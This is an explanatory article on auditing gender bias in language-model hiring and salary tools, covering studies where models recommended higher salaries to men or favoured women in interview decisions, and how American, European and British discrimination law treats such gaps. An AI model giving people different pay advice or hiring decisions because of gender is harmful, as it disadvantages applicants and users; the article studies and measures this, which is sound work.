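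If the tool had favoured men by 8 points in warehouse jobs, with 90 discordant pairs favouring men and 10 favouring women, the overall gap would have been zero and the tool would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Nearly one applicant in ten would still have received a different decision because of gender.

Opposite gaps cancelled out among the American companies that Kline and colleagues tested, and they can also cancel out within a single model. *SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked six older models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, such as a kitchen, a garage or a hospital, and repeated the question 30 times for each place. GPT-4 named one gender significantly more often for 55 of the 62 places. But these strong stereotypes pointed in both directions, and when the researchers averaged the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned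 to the two answers, they found no significant preference for men or women in either private places (p = 0.47) or public ones (p = 0.89).

To estimate how much the true gaps vary, an auditor can subtract the average of the measured gaps' squared standard errors, which is the variance that chance would produce, from the variance of the measured gaps. The square root of the remainder is the estimated standard deviation of the true gaps. An audit should report this figure with the average gap and the gap for each model or occupation.

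### A score for agreement between wordings

Su and colleagues also measured how often the direction of the gap stayed the same when they reworded the question. They used the original wording and four others. One swapped the order of "men" and "women", one changed the instruction about the form of the answer, one rephrased the question slightly, and one added that there was no right or wrong answer. The models answered each wording ten times per place.

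Five wordings make ten pairs. The direction-consistency score is the share of these pairs in which both wordings favour the same gender. If all five agree, the score is 1. If one disagrees with the other four, four of the ten pairs disagree and the score is 0.6. A split of three to two gives 0.4. If each wording's direction were chosen by coin toss, the score would average 0.5, so 0.5 is a better baseline than zero.

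The average score ranged from 0.77 for the small Llama 3 model to 0.96 for GPT-3.5 in places where the model had a significant preference across all five wordings combined. Su and colleagues consider even 0.77 very high, since the score drops to 0.6 if just one wording goes against the other four. But choosing places this way tends to pick out the consistent ones, because preferences in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Across all places, a small DeepSeek model averaged only 0.50, no better than coin tosses.

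The score is more useful if the auditor also reports which wording disagrees. For the small Llama 3 model, the version with "women" before "men" agreed with the other wordings only 42% of the time, while each of the others averaged about 80%. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the order of the answers, which an auditor can balance. The score also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a model that answers "men" six times out of ten with every wording gets a perfect 1, the same as one that always answers "men".

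### Higher salary advice for men in four models

Born and colleagues tested the advice that models give people negotiating a job offer, using 86,000 requests across two studies. The first study had 6,000 requests, in which users stated their gender, were 35 or 45 years old, and worked as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. The open-ended questions were modelled on those that professionals on executive courses had asked an AI negotiation coach. In all six combinations of age and occupation, the models recommended higher salaries to men, by $2,408 on average (95% interval $2,097 to $2,720).

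The second study tested preregistered hypotheses. The team sent 20,000 requests to each of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. All four again recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, with effect sizes (d) from 0.14 to 0.56, and in every model it was far larger than chance would explain.

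The models also suggested a wider salary range to men. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4-mini's was only about $2,500 wider for men. Born and colleagues interpret a wider range as encouragement to consider more possible outcomes. Part of the difference may come from the higher salaries suggested to men, if models set the range as a percentage of the target.

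The average salary gap across the four models was $5,820, but no model had a gap close to that. Born and colleagues advise readers to look at the direction of the gap and at the individual models instead. The gaps vary so much in size that the average depends on how much weight each model gets. With equal weights, Claude accounts for about two thirds of it. The published figures imply an average gap of about $2,900 for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, and about $2,500 for all three models other than Claude.

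The evidence that these four models favour men is overwhelming, but the evidence about models in general is much weaker. The published 95% interval for the average, $5,547 to $6,092, is narrow because it describes only these four models, and a fifth could easily fall outside it. If the four were a random sample of all models, the interval for the average of all models would run from roughly $5,000 favouring women to $16,600 favouring men, because there are only four figures and they vary widely. The sign test also provides only weak evidence about models in general, with a p-value of 0.125 even though all four models favour men.

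Agreement between the two studies makes it less likely that one design choice produced the gap. The first stated gender openly, the second used names, and their requests had different formats. But both studies used English requests about professional jobs in the United States, and the second used only names typical of white Americans.

The advice to women and men differed in more than salary. In the first study, most mentions of childcare support (80%) and parental leave (69%) were in advice to women. Most mentions of work with clients (89%), severance pay (64%) and company shares or stock options (61%) were in advice to men. Standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often for both.

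In the second study, the models ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked ten significantly higher in the advice to women and 14 significantly higher in the advice to men. The odds that a model gave remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women, and the figure for parental leave was almost the same. Stock options and help with moving house had the largest differences in favour of men, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference, although women had received 68% of the mentions of mental health support and wellness programmes in the first study.

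These 24 differences are not independent, because a model that moves parental leave up the ranking for women has to move something else down, which can then look like a priority for men. Better evidence of a pattern comes from 500 American adults, who rated how strongly they associated each term with a family's breadwinner or its main carer. The more they associated a term with caring, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women (a correlation of magnitude 0.71), and this held in all four models.

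Born and colleagues call such advice discrimination, but they did not test whether anyone followed it or earned less as a result.

### Interview decisions that mostly favour women

The audit by Gao and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies, invented matching applicants, and asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each of the thirteen models, which came from seven developers, judged 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman at temperature 0.

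The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by margins ranging from 0.18 points for Gemma 4 31B to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no detectable gap.

| Model | Release | Gap in interview invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 1.92 points favouring men |
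| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 5.80 points favouring women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 1.85 points favouring women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.84 points favouring women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 0.41 points favouring women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 0.53 points favouring women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | Not detected (0.03 favouring women) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 0.68 points favouring women |
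| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 2.12 points favouring women |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 0.63 points favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not detected (0.11 favouring men) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 0.18 points favouring women |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 0.67 points favouring women |

The dates are those that Gao and colleagues list.

The average gap is again a poor summary. Across the twelve later models it is 1.1 points in favour of women, but Claude 3 Haiku accounts for more than 40% of the sum of the gaps, and the median is about 0.65 points. Excluding the small part of the variation that is due to chance, the true gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

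Eleven of the twelve later estimates lean towards women, which gives a p-value of 0.006 in a sign test. With only the newest model from each of the seven developers, six of seven estimates lean towards women and the p-value rises to 0.125. The second test discards useful data, but it shows how much the lower p-value depends on treating related models as independent.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias turned an early preference for men into one for women. The gaps in successive OpenAI models fit this idea, going from 1.92 points favouring men to 1.85 points favouring women and then to no detectable gap. However, GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, and its preference for men does not appear in every audit. An and colleagues found that it gave women higher scores, and Wang and colleagues found that it ranked women's résumés higher. In the yes-or-no test,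 GPT-3.5 invited 91% of applicants, so its preference mattered only for the few it turned down. The audits may also have tested different versions of the model.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Born and colleagues tested four models, and the audit by Gao and colleagues included three of them, so a different choice of models can't fully explain the contrast. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, tested the fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two of the other three.

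| Model | Salary advice (Born and colleagues) | Interview decision (Gao and colleagues) | Score for a Japanese job (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Favours men | Not tested | Favours women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours men | No gap detected | Favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Favours men | No gap detected | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favours men | Favours women | No gap detected |

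The results do not conflict, because they concern different questions. A model can invite a woman to an interview slightly more often than a man and still advise her to ask for less money. The salaries it suggests may reflect texts in which women earn less, while its training may have made it less likely to reject women. This explanation is plausible but untested. Born and colleagues say their experiment cannot show whether the difference comes from the original training data, later training or something else.

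Gerszberg and colleagues provide better evidence that checking a gap's direction matters. The models they tested mostly favoured women on qualifications and hiring but men on pay, with GPT-4 and Gemini the exceptions on pay. The résumés and names were the same throughout, so the reversal can't be due to different applicants. Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women with one version of the prompt, whereas the pay gap, averaged over all industries, was less than three cents per dollar for every model. These models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

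These models made their pay offers as hiring managers, so the difference between advising a candidate and deciding for an employer does not alone explain the reversal. Questions about pay also don't always produce answers that favour men. Geiger and colleagues detected a gap in ChatGPT's suggestions only when the graduate asked, not when the hiring manager did.

An employer who used one model for both hiring and pay might therefore favour women at the first stage and men at the second. Subtracting one gap from the other would be wrong, because a man who misses an interview gains nothing from a higher salary offered to another man, and a woman who gets the job still earns less than an equally qualified man would.

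### Preferences that depend on the job or the occasion

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six smaller models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to choose whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. They repeated the test with the order of the candidates reversed.

| Model | Women chosen, "Mr." first | Women chosen, "Ms." first | Average |
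|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 93% |

With "Mr." first, the six models chose women 47% of the time on average, but most of them were far from an even split. Three favoured men and three favoured women, although Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi state in their summary that most models tend to favour men. Ministral appeared to favour men only because it favoured whoever came first. When the two orders are averaged, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 still favour men.

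Llama 3.1, the most stable of the six models, chose the woman for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs, so its preference for men disappeared in care work but did not reverse. Across broad groups of occupations, the share of women it chose had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of advertisements that explicitly asked for a woman. Weighting the groups by size lowered the correlation to 0.68. The other models also tended to choose women more often in occupations where employers asked for them, though they differed in which gender they favored overall. Models can therefore share a stereotype about occupations even when their average gaps have different directions.

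The direction of the gap can also depend on which jobs the auditor compares. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that, across all advertisements with the necessary data, the jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose the woman paid about 3% less than those for which it chose the man. Among jobs in the same occupation and state, those for which it chose the woman paid more. The difference vanished once the analysis also accounted for job characteristics, especially whether a job was full-time, part-time or an internship. These comparisons measure different things, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the data.

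The direction of a gap may even change with the time of year. *Gender Bias in Large Language Model Brand Recommendations* reports on 1,279 requests for gift ideas made to Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. In the requests about Christmas, the models named 28% to 61% fewer brands when the gift was for a woman or girl. In those about Valentine's Day, Gemini named 8.8% more brands for women. But the Valentine's requests were made later and included boyfriends and girlfriends, while the Christmas ones were about spouses, partners and children, so the occasion may not be the only reason for the change. A longer list of brands is also not clearly better for the recipient.

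In contrast, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found that the preference for women persisted with Japanese prompts, names and résumé formats, although women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. Women received higher scores in finance and healthcare, and as candidates for finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse. They also scored 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale for fit with Japanese workplace culture.

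This result makes it less likely that English or the usual American résumé format causes the preference. It gives weaker support to JobFair, the earlier test by Wang and colleagues, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the Japanese résumés by rewriting ones from JobFair's collection. If a feature of the careers in those résumés leads models to favour women, it could affect both studies. Independent résumés by Japanese applicants would be a better test.

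### A steady gap in one system

The results for hiring and salary advice are too inconsistent to show that language models favour men or women in general. There is better support for a narrower claim, such as that recent models tend to favour women slightly in interview decisions, though the size of the gap varies and some models show none.

However, an employer or user usually deals with one model at a time. A woman who asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 for salary advice the way Born and colleagues did faces an average gap of $15,915, and Llama's gap being only a tenth as large doesn't help her. Similarly, if the tool in the worked audit turns a man down because of his gender, he gains nothing from another company's tool favouring men.

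For a single system, the auditor should check whether the gap keeps the same direction across the employer's own jobs, prompts and applicants, and repeat the test when the model changes. If the tool favours women in nursing and men in warehouse work, the employer has two gaps to correct, even if they average to zero. If two equally reasonable prompt wordings produce opposite gaps, the auditor can't say that the model generally favours either gender. But once the employer uses one of those wordings for every applicant, the gap it produces affects every applicant.

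## What the law asks before a gap counts as discrimination

The worked audit's 2-point gap in favour of women is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether an employer breaks the law by using the tool depends first on what a rejected man alleges. American, European and British law all distinguish treating someone worse because of their sex from applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex. The two claims need different evidence, and a matched-pair audit mainly provides evidence for the first.

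### Two kinds of claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to reject, dismiss or underpay someone because of their sex. Doing so is called disparate treatment. The Supreme Court's test in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020) closely resembles a matched pair. An employer violates the law if it would have decided differently had the employee been of the other sex, even if it also had other reasons.

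Disparate impact comes from a rule that is the same for everyone. An example in Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) is a requirement that employees can lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is illegal unless the business needs it. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. They proceed in three steps, which the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

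1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as the use of a screening tool, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

European and British law use different names and slightly different tests.

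| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law on sex discrimination at work | Title VII | Directive 2006/54/EC | Equality Act 2010 |
| Worse treatment because of sex | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination | Direct discrimination |
| Neutral practice that disadvantages one sex | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination | Indirect discrimination |
| What justifies the neutral practice | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |

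American courts generally require proof of a discriminatory motive for disparate treatment, whereas a British employer can discriminate directly even when it means well. The leading case, James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), concerned a man of 61 who had to pay 75 pence at a public swimming pool while his wife, also 61, got in free. To help pensioners, the council gave free entry to anyone who had reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in his favour because he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

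### Which claim a matched-pair audit supports

A matched-pair audit tests whether a tool's answer changes with the applicant's gender, which is the central issue in disparate treatment. It doesn't measure how the tool affects the men and women who actually apply.

Suppose a tool ignores names but rejects everyone who has spent a year or more out of work, and advances half of the rest. If 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have had such a break, the tool advances 35% of the women and 45% of the men. The impact ratio is 0.78, which American regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign. A matched-pair audit would find no gap, because both versions of each résumé show the same work history.

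A tool that slightly prefers women's names but penalizes career breaks could advance equal shares of male and female applicants if the men had fewer breaks. There would be no disparate impact, but a man who lost an interview because of his name could still complain of disparate treatment.

The man would have to address the employer's motive. An American employer that bought the tool in good faith will say it never meant to treat men differently. He might answer that the employer let a system that responds to sex make its decision, or he might bring a disparate impact claim against the tool as a whole. American courts have not settled how a model's response to a name fits these categories. The denial is much less convincing if the employer kept using the tool after seeing an audit that showed the gap.

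In the European Union and Britain, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court could infer discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. A gap found in an audit of the employer's own tool, using its prompt and the kind of résumés it receives, would probably count as such a fact. A published benchmark result for the same model would be much weaker evidence, because the gap often changes with the task.

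### An audit that tested both

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) designed an audit with American law in mind and examined both kinds of evidence. They used the 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. Two thirds of these applicants were women. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each résumé and interview transcript and had it rate how strongly it recommended hiring the person, on a scale from 1 to 5.

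The team first compared the real men and women, as a disparate impact case would. If the district had required a score of 5, a larger share of women than men would have passed, though the estimate was imprecise. With a cut-off of 4 or 3, the rates were nearly equal. Any apparent impact therefore depended on the cut-off. The comparison also could not separate a preference for women from better qualifications among the women who applied.

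To separate them, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed other clues such as references to a husband or wife. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the versions. They generally rated the women's versions higher, by no more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

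GPT-3.5's preference for women persisted when the team reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. It also persisted when they told the model to follow the federal guidelines on disparate treatment and disparate impact. These models are old, and the team ran the extra checks on only one of them.

Gaebler and colleagues also removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the real applications. This had little effect on the impact ratios, and models could still infer gender from what remained. An employer that hides names can therefore still face a disparate impact claim, even if its tool would pass a matched-pair audit based on names.

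They say the matched comparison typically understates disparate impact, since it misses any effect of gender that comes through details other than the name. But the matched gap can be larger than the disparate impact when those details shift the model's output in the opposite direction from the name, as in the example of men with fewer career breaks.

### The four-fifths rule and the standard deviations

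The best-known numerical test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

The 0.8 threshold in the Guidelines was never a strict boundary. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

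The statistical test comes from two Supreme Court cases of 1977. Castaneda v. Partida concerned the selection of grand jurors in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican-American. Over eleven years, only 339 of the 870 people summoned (39%) were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

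Hazelwood School District v. United States applied this reasoning to hiring. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. Measured against the whole area, where 15.4% of teachers were Black, the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If the city of St. Louis was excluded because it made special efforts to recruit Black teachers, the figure was 5.7% and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The verdict therefore depended on whom the Court counted as potential applicants. A matched-pair audit avoids this difficulty because it supplies its own applicants.

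Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the conventional 5% significance threshold, and three to a p-value of about 0.003. The table shows the results of both tests for the worked audit and two other examples.

| Example | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Standard deviations from equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked audit, treated as two separate groups of 2,000 | 0.96 | Passes | 1.3 |
| Worked audit, treated as 2,000 matched pairs | 0.96 | Passes | 3.1 |
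| Employer advances 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men | 0.60 | Fails | 0.9 |
| Employer advances 52% of 20,000 women and 50% of 20,000 men | 0.96 | Passes | 4.0 |

The first two rows describe the same decisions. The paired figure of 3.1 is the correct one here because the audit used each résumé twice. If the applicants had been 2,000 real women and 2,000 real men, each with their own career, 1.3 would be the correct figure, and a court would have little reason to suspect the tool.

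In the third row, women's selection rate is 60% of men's, below four fifths. But if someone picked 8 of the 20 applicants at random, the numbers of women and men picked would differ by at least this much 65% of the time. One more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.80, and the employer would pass. A small company can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance, which is why the Guidelines make an exception for small numbers.

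The last row shows the reverse case, a gap that easily passes the four-fifths rule but is four standard deviations from equality because there are so many applicants. The same rates would reach two standard deviations with only about 5,000 applicants of each gender.

American appeals courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large enough to matter in practice. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), the court for most of New England considered the Boston police's hair test for drugs. More than 99% of white and more than 98% of Black officers and cadets passed. The city argued that so small a difference had no practical significance. The court held that the officers did not need to show practical significance, because it considered the concept too vague to apply consistently. Statistical significance was enough for the first of the three steps.

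The court for New York had taken a different view in Waisome v. Port Authority (1991), which concerned a written exam for promotion to police sergeant. Of the 64 Black candidates, 50 passed (78%), as did 455 of the 508 white candidates (90%). The difference was 2.7 standard deviations, and the impact ratio was 0.87. The court found the difference too small to matter in practice, partly because it would have fallen below two standard deviations if two more Black candidates had passed.

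A 2-point gap among 20,000 real applicants of each gender might therefore be enough to start a case in Boston but not in New York. The employer could still defend the tool at the second step by showing that it selects people who do the job well.

### How European and British courts judge statistics

European and British courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In Seymour-Smith (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British law that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court said the usual test was whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than of men could comply, and it did not think these figures showed such a gap. However, it added that a smaller difference could be enough if it persisted over a long period.

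When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords decided in 2000 that the difference had lasted long enough to count, but that the government had justified the rule. The ratio of the two percentages was 0.89, which would have passed the four-fifths rule. So in European law, a consistent direction can partly make up for a small effect.

The European Court also asks national courts to check that statistics cover enough people and do not reflect chance or a short-lived pattern. The employer who advanced 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men would probably not have to justify the gap on those numbers alone. If the worked audit's 52% and 50% were rates among real applicants, the difference would be much smaller than in Seymour-Smith. Even several years of such figures might not persuade a court that men were at a particular disadvantage.

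Claimants do not have to explain why a practice puts their group at a disadvantage. In Essop v Home Office (2017), the British Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion exam that ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.1%, but nobody knew what caused it. The Court held that proof of the disadvantage was enough to require the employer to justify the exam. This could matter a great deal for language models, because even developers often can't explain their models' scores.

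### Why disparate treatment has no minimum size

These thresholds help courts decide whether a neutral practice has a disparate impact. A claim of disparate treatment is about what happened to an individual, so the employer can't defend itself by showing that it treated most men fairly. If it pays one woman $899 less because a model responded to "Ms.", it has treated her worse because of her sex, no matter how small the average gap among its employees is.

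The person must have suffered some harm, but the Supreme Court held in Muldrow v. City of St. Louis (2024), a case about a police sergeant whose department moved her to another post, that the harm need not be significant. An employer also acts unlawfully even if sex is only part of its motive, according to Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. NPR quotes Lucas in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). She was warning companies against diversity targets, but the rule applies to any employment decision based partly on sex.

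Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination, also called disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the passage of Title VII that rules it out. Employers can use the defence against a disparate impact claim, which concerns a criterion such as strength or experience, because they may be able to show that the criterion is a sensible way to choose employees. Disparate treatment of men and women uses sex itself as the criterion, which Title VII forbids even where it would save money. The law makes a narrow exception for jobs that require a man or a woman, such as some acting roles.

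An employer cannot justify treating women differently by citing a true statement about averages. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the Los Angeles water department, which had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Many women do not, and the Court held that Title VII protects individuals. A model that offered a woman lower pay because women generally earn less would be making the same kind of inference, known as statistical discrimination.

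Men have the same protection as women. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an extra burden that some courts had placed on members of majority groups. The ruling matters for language models because many hiring audits find gaps favouring women.

The law sets no minimum gap, but a small one makes an individual claim hard to prove. In the worked audit, the tool rejected the male version of 1,000 résumés and advanced the female version of 100 of them. Some of those 100 differences are due only to randomness in the tool's answers. A rejected man relying on the audit alone could therefore show at most about a 10% chance that he would have advanced as a woman, while a civil court normally decides based on what is more likely than not.

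He might be able to get better evidence about his own case from a model than from a human recruiter. If a court gave him access to the same version of the tool, an expert could submit his résumé several hundred times with men's names and several hundred times with women's. If the tool advanced 90% of the women's versions and 20% of the men's, that would be strong evidence about his case, whatever the average gap.

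### American federal policy in December 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact but has not abolished it. President Trump's April 2025 executive order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring report in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then decided to stop disparate-impact investigations. The commission's only Democratic member, Kalpana Kotagal, objected to its enforcement plan and pointed to possible biases in AI hiring tools, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

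On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The office argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race or sex to avoid lawsuits, which is itself discrimination. In its view, unequal results should lead to liability only where they suggest the employer probably discriminated on purpose.

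The opinion proposes three limits. An employer would only have to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless the applicant showed otherwise. The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the difference and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one. A screening tool with any plausible connection to the job would be very hard to challenge under these rules.

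The opinion is the executive branch's interpretation and, as Crowell & Moring point out, does not have the force of law. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, it will probably make it harder for the EEOC to sue. Applicants can still sue under the statute, but employers will probably defend themselves with the opinion's arguments.

On December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to approve a final rule rescinding the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). The rule removes the four-fifths standard, but employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*). Employers can no longer assume that the EEOC will accept a ratio of 0.8 or investigate a lower one. The threshold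 of two to three standard deviations comes from the Supreme Court, which the EEOC cannot overrule, and judges may still cite four fifths as a rule of thumb.

The commission also stopped requiring companies with at least 100 employees to report the sex and race of their workforce each year. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how one of these reports supported a case against a waste company accused of rejecting women as truck drivers. The company had employed one woman among roughly 50 people over four years. Lucas argued that the reports lead people to assume that every difference is discrimination and pressure companies to hire by quota. Kotagal replied that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data.

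These changes don't weaken the ban on disparate treatment, so evidence that a tool responds to an applicant's gender is at least as relevant to federal enforcement as before. Most recent hiring audits find a preference for women, and such a finding might interest the EEOC's current leadership, which has made discrimination against men one of its priorities.

### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to screen applications. Rejected applicants sued the company in 2023, in the first broad challenge to such software. An early issue was whether the seller of a tool could be liable at all, since employers make the hiring decisions. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent.

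On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin also let most of the plaintiffs' newer claims against Workday proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California law can apply even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin kept a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

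The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against women, but the June ruling determines only which claims may continue, not whether the software disadvantages women or anyone else. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology evaluates only qualifications, not protected traits. If true, that would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment. It would not be enough to defeat a claim about employment gaps, because a tool can count gaps against applicants without knowing anything else about them.

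### Rules written for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and race, and the employer must publish them. The rules call for data from real use of the tool when enough is available, so an audit based on invented matched pairs would not normally satisfy them.

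Gaebler and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 requires nothing further when an audit finds a disparity. An impact ratio of 0.6 would therefore embarrass an employer without breaking that law, though it could help a claimant under another. They also note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months.

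California has explicitly applied its existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested a tool for bias, how well they tested it, and what they did about the result. A careful matched-pair audit could therefore help an employer defend itself, but ignoring the audit could count against the employer. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many companies to tell applicants when such a system makes important decisions about them. Changes in federal policy do not bind California's courts or agencies on state law.

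In 2024 Colorado passed an act requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whether through unequal treatment or unequal impact. The legislature later postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026. The governor had asked for changes from the day he signed it, so an employer should check the current text before relying on the original duties.

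The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for likely biases, and employers must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU institutions have moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The Act sets no limit on the size of a gender gap. Existing laws on direct and indirect discrimination apply to employers whether they use a model or a human recruiter.

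### When a chatbot advises a private user

A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request has much less protection. Title VII binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and the company behind a general chatbot is normally none of these to her. The federal law on equal access to hotels, restaurants and similar businesses covers race and religion but not sex. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers sex and applies to businesses of every kind, but a claimant generally must prove intentional discrimination.

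British law looks more promising for her. The Equality Act forbids anyone who provides a service to the public from treating a user worse because of sex, whether or not the user pays. A 2004 EU directive has a similar rule for goods and services, but it covers services normally provided for payment, so it is unclear whether it applies to free chatbots. The AI Act's hiring rules do not help, because they cover systems intended for recruitment, and a general chatbot does not become one when a user asks about pay.

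Even under the British rule, she would have to show that the advice was worse for her. If the chatbot advised her to ask for less than it advised a man to, as models did in the test by Born and colleagues, she could argue that anyone would prefer the higher figure. The company could reply that a high request can backfire and that she was free to ignore the advice. The question seems untested in court.

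But if the employer asks the same model what to offer her and follows its answer, the employer is responsible for the offer. If the offer is lower because she is a woman, she can bring an ordinary sex discrimination claim.

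## When treating men and women differently is wrong, and when it is right

A chatbot's advice may wrong a woman even where the law gives her little help. Giving her a lower salary figure than a man is hard to defend. Advice that differs in content is harder to judge. For example, models prioritized parental leave and flexible hours more when Born and colleagues gave the user a woman's name, and some women would want exactly that advice.

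### Whether a good guess about a user is discrimination

Born and colleagues didn't mention children, a partner or priorities in their requests, yet the models gave men and women different advice. The researchers conclude that the models must have inferred what users wanted from the gender cue, and they call this discrimination even if women on average really do care more about leave.

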